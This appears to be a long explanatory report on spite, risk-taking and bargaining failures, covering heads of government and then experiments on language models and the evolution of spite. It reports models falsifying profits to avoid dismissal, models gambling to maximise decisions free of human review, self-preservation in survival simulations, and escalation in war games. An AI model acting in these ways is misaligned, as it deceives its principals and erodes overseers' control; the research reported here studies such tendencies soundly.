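His other study suggests that the practical motive can be powerful without any unusual preference. Dafoe compared each leader's behaviour at different points in their time in office, across many countries. New leaders have more reason to build a reputation, because other governments know less about them and they have more years ahead to benefit from it. Leaders' early behaviour differed greatly from their later behaviour, in the ways his theory predicts. A leader's sense of honour presumably doesn't fade much over a few years in office, so it probably doesn't explain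 the change.

The same idea could help to separate presidents' motives. A president in his last months in office has little personal use for a reputation, so if Southern presidents were still much more reluctant to back down then, it would suggest that they valued honour for its own sake. The test would be imperfect, because a departing president may want to protect the country's reputation for his successor.

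### Scoring leaders on their willingness to fight

The earlier calculation showed that two sides that like risk may have no peaceful division they both prefer to fighting. A much milder taste for risk can matter when some information is hidden. In the first example of hidden costs, a risk-neutral A asks for 70 instead of a safe 55 only if the chance that B will give in is above 62.5 per cent. If A's utility is its payoff plus 20, raised to the power of 1.5, the threshold falls to 42 per cent. Two sides with that attitude to risk could still settle if they knew each other's costs.

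Researchers can't measure the risk attitudes of heads of government by offering them a choice of lotteries, so they infer them from other evidence. In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) studied when great powers started military disputes with their rivals between 1816 and 1975. They focused on uncertainty about the international system, which should deter cautious leaders and may attract risk-seeking ones. They found that the effect of the system depended on leaders' attitude to risk. Arms races, shifts in power and the rival's record of disputes also mattered, but nuclear weapons had no systematic effect.

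Much of this work has a problem with circularity. If a researcher calls leaders risk-seeking because they started wars, finding that risk-seeking leaders start wars adds nothing. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, tried to avoid this by scoring national leaders from 1875 to 2004 on their lives before and outside office. Their simplest scale uses 11 facts about each leader, such as whether they had seen combat, had been a rebel or had come to power by irregular means. They set the direction of the scale by entering Hitler as an example of a hawk and the Dalai Lama as an example of a dove.

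The most hawkish leader is estimated to be roughly twice as likely to start a conflict as the most dovish, but the chance is still low, at about 6 per cent compared with about 3 per cent. These are the two extremes, so the difference between most leaders is smaller.

The longer versions of the scale, which use 36 facts, are also partly circular. It isn't obvious whether being a lawyer, an orphan or a divorcee should make someone more warlike. Carter and Smith explain in their appendix that they settled such questions by checking how each fact correlated with starting disputes, and reversed the scoring of 14 facts accordingly. The simplest scale doesn't have this problem.

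A leader can be hawkish without having a taste for risk, though. A former rebel who now governs has seen force succeed and may simply expect it to succeed again. Combat experience could change how bad a leader thinks war is without changing how they feel about risk.

Hawks may also come to power because a conflict is already likely. Jeff Carter examined this in a later study of crises between 1919 and 2001, summarised in *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*. When circumstances such as a territorial dispute made a crisis likely, doves were more likely than hawks to lose office, and new leaders tended to be more hawkish than the ones they replaced. After allowing for this, he still found that hawks started more crises than doves. The gap was widest when leaders were secure in office, presumably because they could then do what they wanted.

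### Vengeful voters

A leader may also act on the public's preferences. Stein (2015), in *War and Revenge*, argues that some democracies are more warlike because their citizens believe more strongly in revenge, which makes it easier for leaders to win support for a war. Stein used the death penalty as a sign of such beliefs and found that democracies that had kept it for longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts.

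The death penalty is a rough measure of vengefulness, because many people support it in the belief that it deters murder, and governments sometimes abolish it against the wishes of most voters. Japan has kept it and hasn't fought a war since 1945, so other things also affect whether a country goes to war.

Evidence about individuals makes the connection more believable. In *An Eye for an Eye*, Liberman (2006) similarly used support for the death penalty to study American opinion on the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq. He expected people who favour harsh punishment of criminals to be readier to support a war that punishes a state that seems evil, and to get more satisfaction from it, and he found evidence for such a link. But neither study shows that leaders themselves are vengeful. A president with no desire for revenge might reject a settlement because voters would be furious to see the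 enemy go unpunished.

### Gambling on war to stay in office

Leaders who care about keeping their jobs can also behave as if they liked risk. Goemans and Fey (2009), in *Risky but Rational*, model a leader who cares only about staying in office and has no taste for gambling. The leader needs the support of more than half of the $n$ people who can remove them. If $s(x)$ is the chance that each of these people supports the leader after an outcome $x$, the leader's chance of survival is approximately

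$$u(x) = \Phi\!\left[\sqrt{n}\,\left(s(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat for very bad and very good outcomes and steep in between, where a slightly better result can save the leader.

The table applies the formula to 200 supporters. Outcomes are on a scale where 100 is total victory, and each person's chance of supporting the leader equals the outcome as a percentage. The gamble is a coin-flip between an outcome 20 points better than expected and one 20 points worse.

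| Expected outcome | Chance of keeping office without the gamble | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 40 | 8% | 46% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 92% | 54% |
| 70 | 99.8% | 75% |

A leader heading for an outcome of 40 will almost certainly lose office, so a worse defeat would make little difference to them, while a lucky result could save them. Gambling is therefore attractive even if it makes the average outcome worse. A coin-flip between 10 and 60 averages only 35, but it gives the leader a 46 per cent chance of staying in office. The same leader would refuse such gambles when heading for 60.

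The other side could prevent the gamble by offering better terms, but doing so may endanger its own leader. Suppose A's leader needs at least 50 to be reasonably safe. Both leaders can survive a settlement if B's leader needs only 40, but not if B's leader needs 67, in which case A's leader may prefer to let B gamble. Goemans and Fey show that a settlement is possible when the side that is doing badly has supporters who are easier to satisfy than the other side's.

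This can happen even when neither leader is misinformed. The cause is an unusual commitment problem between a leader and the leader's own supporters. The supporters would do better if they could promise to keep a leader who accepts a poor peace in office, but once the leader has accepted one, they have no reason to do so.

Goemans and Fey's example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the war. They were pessimistic about winning by other means. They had refused to give the working class more political power, and were counting on conquered land and payments from the enemy to reward workers for their sacrifices. They feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. Britain's leaders could offer their workers the vote instead, so they depended less on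 the terms of peace. The British knew about the submarine threat, but still demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees".

The case fits the model well, but Goemans and Fey offer it as an illustration, and a single war can't show how often leaders gamble for this reason. Overconfidence may also have contributed. The German naval staff had predicted that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months, and anyone who believed this would have thought the gamble good for the country as well.

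### When a gamble is evidence of a taste for gambling

Fearon thought that leaders who like risk were rare. Goemans and Fey reply that he meant leaders who like risk in any situation, and that leaders who take risks only when they are losing may be common. The two kinds can be equally dangerous in bargaining, because either may reject a settlement that a cautious leader would accept. But a guarantee of safety after leaving office might persuade a leader who takes risks because he fears removal to accept a poor peace, while it would do little to sway one who enjoys risk.

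A reckless decision by a leader who is about to lose is therefore weak evidence of a risk-seeking preference, since an ordinary leader in the same position would often do the same. A gamble by a leader who is winning and secure at home is much stronger evidence. In the table, an ordinary leader heading for 60 would cut his chance of survival from 92 per cent to 54 per cent by gambling. Hitler, Fearon's possible exception, was in a strong position when he attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, but he expected a quick victory, so it is hard to tell how much of a gamble he thought he was taking.

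## Spite, risk-seeking and group bias in language models

Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can easily run one through the same negotiation a thousand times, changing one word or one payoff each time, which would be impossible with a head of government. Interpreting the results is harder, because a model will play a vindictive landlord if a user asks it to, and its training text probably describes most of the games that economists use to measure spite.

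In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes a standard of evidence for saying that an AI system has a preference. The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned about the suffering that conflict between advanced AI systems could cause. Taylor defines a system as having a preference for an outcome if it chooses actions that it believes will make the outcome more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. A pattern that appears in a narrower range of contexts is only a tendency. For example, a model that punishes cheats in one game has a punitive tendency, but it would count as vengeful only if it also went after people who had wronged it in negotiations, office work and other settings.

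Taylor suggests checking that different tests of the same trait agree, that small changes in wording don't alter the result, and that the result predicts what the model does in new situations.

Prompted behaviour doesn't meet this standard if it disappears when the prompt is removed. Training can make it harder to tell whether a model is acting a part. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models on answers to questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 questions changed the models' behaviour well beyond the questionnaires. But the models were also told that they were research systems built to "simulate personality profiles", so they may have learned to act a part.

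### Paying to hurt a rival

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) came closest to giving models a money-destruction game. Eight models each chose between four ways of giving points to themselves and to a rival model. Each could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the rival had supposedly chosen. The table shows the options in one version, with the spite weight a model would need to prefer each one.

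| Points for the model | Points for its rival | Least spite weight at which it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.67 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second option. They justified such choices in ethical terms, as good for both sides, although the first option would have given both sides more. Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that hurt its rival badly and also lowered its own score. Taken at face value, this implies a spite weight of at least 0.67. Few people go that far with a stranger. In one-off games where people must pay to destroy another player's money, only about 10 per cent destroy any.

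But the prompts described a 100-point evaluation and told the models who was leading. A model that was trying to win could choose the last option without being spiteful, because that option gives it the biggest lead. A model that merely disliked being behind would choose the second option, as Claude did. To find out whether Llama 4 Maverick was spiteful, the experimenters would have to offer the same options without a score to win.

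Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models questionnaires about envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that being surpassed by a lesser model was "infuriating". This is weak evidence, because the models were prompted to react to being outdone, and most of them denied feeling envy when asked directly.

Punishment games give a better comparison with people. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 4,068 simulated participants and 1,017 human ones watched somebody divide 30 points with another person. Each observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The simulated participants ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and all four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

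People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as punishing required them to give up more points. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule. Their punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, and it depended less on how many points they had to give up. Giving up 9 points to destroy 16 requires a spite weight of about 0.56. The models generally punished only unequal divisions, so their behaviour looks more like vengefulness on somebody else's behalf than general spite. The game was anonymous and was played only once, so punishment couldn't deter anyone.

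However, the experimenters gave each simulated participant a persona, and asking participants to rate their emotions made them more likely to punish. This also happened with people, but the effect was larger in three of the four models. A strong preference shouldn't depend so much on being asked about emotions.

### Rejecting offers and wasting points

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone with a spite weight of $s$ will reject any offer below $100s/(1+s)$, which is 33 at a weight of 0.5. According to the theory in *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), only someone with some spite would reject a positive offer.

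People reject about 16 per cent of offers in the ultimatum game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve freely downloadable models on this game and several others. When given fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points, Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly everything, including fair offers. If this reflected a preference, both models would have a spite weight of about 1 or more.

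Their behaviour in other games rules this out. Gemma 2 cooperated in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player with a spite weight of 1 would never cooperate. Qwen1.5 rarely cooperated there, but in another game it put 89 per cent of its points into a fund that benefited everyone, which no spiteful player would do. By Taylor's standard, neither model has shown a preference for hurting others.

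Test results differ even on how Gemma plays the ultimatum game. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemma model accepted almost all positive offers, and its choices showed less aversion to getting the smaller share than people's do. The studies may have used different model versions or prompts, but either one alone would have been a poor guide to the other's results.

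In the game with the common fund, four copies of a model each received 20 points a round. They could then give up 1 point to take 3 away from another player. This option usually makes people contribute more. The models' final contributions fell in four of the nine cases that Bin Tareaf could compare, and the largest falls were among the models that gave up the most points to punish others.

The typical model bought punishment in 97 per cent of games, but a game counted if any of its four players did so even once in ten rounds. The amounts spent are more informative. Players typically spent 2.5 points a round, enough to take 7.5 from others. The total material loss would be 10 points per player each round, half of what each received. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished anyone.

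*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that some sizes of Qwen 2.5 punished the most generous players. This is harder to excuse than punishing players who contribute too little, which could be a clumsy attempt at deterrence. But the pattern shifted when the wording changed, so it may reflect confusion more than malice.

### Remembered games and reordered options

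A model could reject low offers because it has learned from its training text that people reject them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models rejected unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. It also points out that descriptions of the human experiments are common enough for the models to have learned this pattern from them.

Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs. In his altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, set its cutoff correctly. Qwen3-32B began to reject offers of 30 and below but lost points by still accepting 33 and 37. Its cutoff was about a third of the total, where people often set theirs in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every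 offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting the offer would have earned it 40.

These models didn't compare the payoffs carefully enough for anyone to infer a spite weight from their choices. Teo saw something similar in Qwen 2.5, which cooperated more when a game had no fixed end but didn't change its behaviour in an announced last round. The models seemed to recognise the kind of game without working out what to do in it.

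If an AI agent turns down a good settlement because it is imitating people in its training text, both sides still lose as much as they would if it were really spiteful. But the agent may not behave the same way in a dispute that doesn't resemble a famous experiment.

Small changes in a prompt's layout can also affect behaviour, though less often than changes in its content. When Bin Tareaf changed only how the prompt presented the same information, behaviour shifted reliably in 8 of 71 comparisons. Listing the two actions in the opposite order, for example, reduced Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Changes to the content, such as a new persona or a moral description of the options, made a difference in 56 of 111 comparisons.

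### Attitudes to risk

The evidence on risk is better, because researchers have tested more recent models and checked how stable the answers are. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered nine models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a coin-flip for 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the fixed amount to find where each model switched. The tokens had no value, but the prompt said whether they belonged to the model, to a person or to another AI system.

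| Model | Switching point for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

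The coin-flip is worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral model can choose either option when the fixed amount is exactly 10, so any switching point between about 9.5 and 10.5 is compatible with neutrality. None of the nine models is clearly risk-seeking. Most are risk-neutral, and several become risk-averse when the tokens belong to a person. People are generally more risk-averse than the models. In Kirchkamp and Mill's experiment in Jena, 68 per cent of participants were risk-averse.

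In the standard example, a fight leaves each side with either 80 or −20. A negotiator that handled this gamble the way Claude Opus 5 handles a person's tokens would settle for as little as about 20, whereas a risk-neutral one would need at least 30. If both sides used such a negotiator, the bargaining range would be 60 wide instead of 40.

Higher stakes generally made the more capable models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the choice with gambles worth between $10 and $10 million on average. At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 24 per cent of the average winnings to avoid the gamble, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Telling a model that its tokens would determine how much computing power an AI system received also tended to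 make it more cautious.

OpenAI's full-size models have become more risk-neutral over time. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. As evidence, they found that older models were also closer to neutral when the prompt let them reason first or showed them all the fixed amounts together. A model that chooses this way has no particular risk preference, and might behave differently in a dispute without stated odds.

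Realistic stories produced larger differences between models. In one, an AI system could choose a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or a gamble that would let it make either 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 turned down the gamble, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gambled even when the safe rule allowed 34, because the average of 80 and 10 is 45. They were maximising their freedom from supervision rather than seeking risk, but this could still lead to a dispute with their supervisors.

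Rewording affects these models less than it affects the ones in the bargaining games. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their switching points when Mikaelson and colleagues rephrased the question in dozens of ways. But Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the fixed amounts appeared together or one at a time.

### Losses and threats

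The coin flips in that study could only win the model tokens or win it nothing, but a fight can leave a side worse off than when it started. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models weighed losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, so most of them treated the two nearly alike.

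This could make models harder to settle with than people. Someone who counts losses double values the standard fight at half of 80 minus half of 40, which is 20. A model that counts losses and gains equally values it at 30 and would accept no less in a settlement. The bargaining range would be 60 between two such people but only 40 between two such models. Models could be easier to settle with when one side already holds what is in dispute, because a person holding it would feel any concession as a loss and resist it. A model without that feeling might give way more easily.

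The same study found that no standard theory of choice under risk described Llama 4 Maverick's decisions well. This model seemed the most spiteful in the points game, and its decisions may be erratic in general.

Other experiments threaten the model itself. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model managed a company's financial records and learned that it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money. Four leading models did the job very well while the company made a profit, but tended to report false profits when it made a loss. An agent in that position resembles Goemans and Fey's leader who is about to lose office. It will certainly be dismissed if it reports honestly, so it has little to lose by trying a lie that might fail, and even an agent that dislikes risk could do so.

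Threats can make language models cautious rather than reckless. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents needed energy to stay alive. When energy ran short, some models put their own survival before cooperation, while many groups kept searching together until they all died. Agents told to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area hesitated at its edge, and the danger made them less likely to carry out their orders.

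### Groups of agents

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, who found that people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. They divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then chose one of 13 ways to share points between two others, and giving more to one always meant giving less to the other.

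When one recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the other didn't, the agents favoured the insider. This happened with three sets of payoffs, including ones where each point given to the insider took more or less than a point from the outsider. The bias disappeared when the agents learned that the other group was all human, but it could return if they were unsure whether that was true.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents absorbed group bias from human text, and that a separate norm about treating humans well normally suppresses it. If so, the bias would matter most in disputes between AI agents, because that norm wouldn't apply.

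However, the experiment doesn't show outgroup aggression, because the agents gave up nothing of their own and couldn't help an insider without hurting an outsider. Halevy and colleagues found that people's apparent hostility mostly vanished once they could help their own group without harming outsiders. We can't tell from the AI experiment whether agents would also choose the harmless option.

### Simulated crises

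In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of one language model run eight imaginary countries in each simulation. The countries could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack. All five models tested escalated at times, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

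Escalation of this kind is poor evidence of a conflict-prone preference. Eight self-interested governments that couldn't trust one another might also build up their armies, for the reasons Fearon gives. A model might also escalate because crises in novels and war games usually do. The experiments on first strikes between people suggest that taking away one side's ability to attack would be a better test. Fear could not explain why a model still attacked a country it knew to be harmless when it gained nothing by attacking.

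### When training changes more than one trait

A model that isn't spiteful today might become spiteful with further training. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied how training a model to show one trait affects its other traits. Their 24 traits include spitefulness, punitiveness and a liking for risk, as well as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking.

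For each trait, they wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. They then strengthened the trait in four ways: asking for it in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), showing the model eight examples, training it on 50 example answers, or rewarding it for answers that displayed the trait. They did this to Qwen3.5-9B, to an earlier version of it that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and to the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers from 0 to 100.

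The unintended changes were typically about a quarter as large as the intended one. Across all four methods, the traits formed three main clusters. Spitefulness rose with punitiveness and neuroticism, and fell as agreeableness and care for the user rose. Risk-seeking was in a different cluster, with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. A model that becomes more risk-seeking therefore won't necessarily become more spiteful.

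Training on spiteful answers made models more willing to help with harmful requests (by 1.2 standardised units), more punitive (0.65) and more power-seeking (0.43). But training on narcissism, power-seeking or resource acquisition left spitefulness almost unchanged, even though these traits tend to accompany spite in people. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests a model can become greedy without becoming spiteful.

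Training on some harmless-looking traits made models more spiteful or punitive. Training on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, raised spitefulness by 0.56. Training on cooperation raised punitiveness by 0.62 and made models less agreeable. A developer who wanted a cooperative negotiator could end up with one that punishes too readily. However, the punitiveness test is a renamed test of "harm elaboration", so it may not precisely measure a wish to punish wrongdoers.

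Hunter and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects. The table shows how well each method ranked the effects of training on example answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
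| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Links between traits in human personalities | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The same effect in reverse (how the second trait changes the first) | 0.18 |

The best forecasting method works only if someone has already done the same training on another model. Forecasts from theory or intuition were much less accurate. The third row shows that much of the change had little to do with the trait in question, because training on almost anything shifted a given model in much the same direction. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, became more like it had been before it was trained as an assistant.

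The second row is relevant to the worry that models are only acting. Asking a model to role-play a trait had side effects fairly similar to those of training it to have the trait. Role-play may therefore be an easy way to find out which traits go together, even if it can't show which ones a model has by default.

These results come from one model's grades of what other models wrote, and nobody in the study gave up anything to hurt someone else. Hunter and colleagues ran each training setup only once, and they point out that an example of one trait usually contains hints of others. A spiteful answer is rarely agreeable, so some of the apparent spread from one trait to others was already in the training examples.

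### From test to negotiation

An agent that bargains for a company will have instructions from that company, so the role it is given matters as much as any underlying preference. When Bin Tareaf gave Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B a self-interested persona, both stopped cooperating altogether in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The points game suggests that telling an agent to beat a rival could be worse still. If a company asked its agent to do better than the other side, rather than just to get a good deal, the agent might behave as if it had a spite weight of 1 instead of being merely self-interested.

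The other side can't see those instructions, which creates the same problem as hidden spite in a lawsuit. The problem may be worse when an agent's behaviour depends on details such as the order of the options. In the lawsuit example, A could always avoid a trial by offering 43.3. An agent that rejects offers for no consistent reason might refuse even that, so A could no longer guarantee a settlement by offering more.

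Nobody knows how often any of this would lead to a costly conflict. The most recent models in the spite and punishment experiments described here are a small version of GPT-5 and open models of modest size, while the newest systems have mainly been tested on choices between lotteries. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Taylor raises the harder problem that nobody can yet simulate a serious conflict between powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether any of these tests predicts what the systems would do in one.

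## How selection produces spite, and the proposal to train AI systems without it

In 2023, Macé and colleagues proposed that developers try to avoid the kinds of training that produce spite, which they could do even without a reliable test for it in a finished AI system. They expect this to matter most if alignment fails, meaning that a system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system's goals might be useless to people, but if it isn't spiteful, it still has good reason to settle its disputes.

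Training AI systems without spite helps people only under certain conditions. If every powerful AI system ignored human interests, it would hardly matter to anyone how much they destroyed fighting one another. Macé and colleagues mainly consider conflicts in which at least one system still cares about what people want, so that a fight would destroy something people value. They also worry about a spiteful system that causes suffering because it wants to. They concentrate on preferences rather than bargaining tactics because an agent will usually try to keep its preferences but may drop a tactic at any time.

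The account of how an AI system could become spiteful draws on evolutionary biology and economics, where researchers have long asked how spite could survive.

### Getting ahead by hurting others

An animal that pays to hurt another seems bound to leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't bother. But this changes if success depends on doing better than one's rivals. Suppose that $n$ players compete, and selection favours those whose payoff is furthest above the average of the others. Player $i$ then has a score of

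$$\pi_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j,$$

where $\pi$ stands for a player's payoff. This has the same form as the utility of a spiteful agent, which is its own share minus $s$ times the other's. The most successful players will therefore behave as if they had a spite weight of $1/(n-1)$ towards each rival. With two players, the weight is 1. With ten, it is 1/9, so giving up 1 unit pays only if it costs a rival more than 9. Measuring the lead over the average of all the players, including the player itself, gives the same weight.

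The table shows how this changes the standard dispute (a prize of 100, even chances and costs of 20 each) between two members of such a group.

| Number of competitors | Spite weight towards each rival | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 39.2 |

With fewer than eight competitors, the range is too narrow to survive the 30-point first-strike advantage in the earlier example.

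The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1970) derived the same number from relatedness in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act that lowers the actor's fitness by $c$ and raises another's by $b$ if $rb > c$, where $r$ measures how much more likely the other is to share the actor's genes than a random member of the population. The population includes the actor, which certainly shares its own genes, so the others are on average slightly less related to it than a random member is. In a population of $n$, their average $r$ is $-1/(n-1)$. Selection therefore favours an act that lowers the actor's fitness by $c$ and another member's by $h$ if $h/(n-1) > c$.

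Most animal populations are so large that this weight is practically zero. But Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition*, pointed out that spite can spread even in a species of millions if each animal competes for food or mates with only a few neighbours. They also found that biologists who had predicted spite in earlier models had often assumed such local competition without saying so.

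Sabotage that harms every rival at once can be worthwhile even when there are many competitors. With ten players, giving up 1 unit to take 5 from one rival lowers the rivals' average by only about 0.6, so it isn't worthwhile. Giving up 1 unit to take 5 from every rival lowers their average by 5, which is worthwhile however many rivals there are.

### Tournaments that reward spite

Competitions between AI programs can create the same incentive by accident. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses tournaments in which people submit strategies for a game and every strategy plays every other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known ones, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat won, by cooperating at first and then copying its opponent's last move. It defects only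 after its opponent has, so it can never outscore the opponent it is facing, and with just two entrants it could at best have tied. It won because it did fairly well against many different opponents.

Tournament organisers usually reward a high rank, since paying entrants in proportion to their points would mean paying people just for entering. Oesterheld imagines that players occasionally get a chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, without losing any themselves and without the opponent finding out. A player who wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank does, because the opponent may drop below them. They would even give up a few of their own points to do it.

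Ranking can also produce more spite than the formula implies. If only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, a match between them is practically zero-sum, however many others take part. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players can't hurt each other without losing much themselves, but that more complex games may offer many opportunities to do so.

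His solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group, so nobody can rise by hurting an opponent. The drawback is that each strategy is tested against fewer opponents, 20 instead of 39 if there are 40 entrants. Outsiders could also bring the incentive back by publishing a combined ranking that people care about. Organisers could make this harder by keeping the scores secret, but then nobody would know whether the runner-up had almost won.

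The split does not address risk-seeking, which ranking also rewards. Oesterheld compares two strategies. One reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth. The other has a 10 per cent chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores nothing. The second strategy averages only 10 points, but it is the better choice if only the top few places win a prize.

### Spite that others can see

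Selection can favor spite even when it depends only on a person's own payoff, because others may give way to someone they know to be spiteful. Economists study this by assuming that people act on their preferences and that the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

In the earlier Chicken game, a player with a spite weight above 1/3 always insists. If everyone can see who is spiteful, ordinary players will yield to spiteful ones, which gives the following average payoffs in resources.

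| | Against an ordinary player | Against a spiteful player |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player gets | 40 | 30 |
| Spiteful player gets | 70 | 10 |

A lone spiteful player gets 70 in every dispute while the other players average about 40, so spite spreads. It stops spreading when 60 per cent of players are spiteful, because spiteful players then meet each other too often. At that point everyone averages 34, and 40 per cent of disputes end in a fight, compared with 25 per cent before there was any spite.

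Possajennikov (2000), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, showed that selection can favour spite in games with strategic substitution, where the more one player does something, the less the other gains by doing it too. In Chicken, insisting earns a player an extra 20 if the other yields but loses 20 if the other insists, so others back off from a player who is sure to insist. When efforts reinforce each other, as when two people carry a piano, selection can favour visible altruism instead, because people work harder alongside someone they expect to work hard.

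A population can also end up with a mixture of preferences, as in the Chicken example. In *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, Cheikbossian and Peña studied people who contribute to a common fund and differ in how much they want to help or harm others. They varied how much one person's effort raises the value of another's, and found that a population can split into types with different preferences.

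Visible spite also gets a side better terms in bargaining. Suppose the two sides in the standard dispute always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. If both have a spite weight of 0.5, they get 50 each, the same as two ordinary sides, but neither would want to become less spiteful, because a side that lost its spite while the other kept it would get only 43.3. Selection keeps pushing both weights towards 1, where the range vanishes. Neither side gains in the end, and both have less and less room for error. Heifetz and Segev (2004) analysed a similar trait in *The Evolutionary Role of Toughness in Bargaining*.

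### When nobody can see it

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that selection does not favour spite or altruism if players can't see one another's preferences. In Chicken, ordinary players can then respond only to how often players in general insist. As long as fewer than half of the players are spiteful, the ordinary ones can insist just often enough that half of all players insist, and everyone averages 40. If more than half are spiteful, the spiteful players do worse than the ordinary ones. They may also do worse in other situations, because someone with a spite weight of 0.4 will give up 10 to make someone else lose 30, even when nobody is watching.

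Real cases probably fall in between. If opponents recognise a lone spiteful player 10 per cent of the time, it gets 70 in those disputes and 40 in the rest, an average of 43. Spite will then spread only if it lowers the player's payoff by less than 3 per dispute in other ways.

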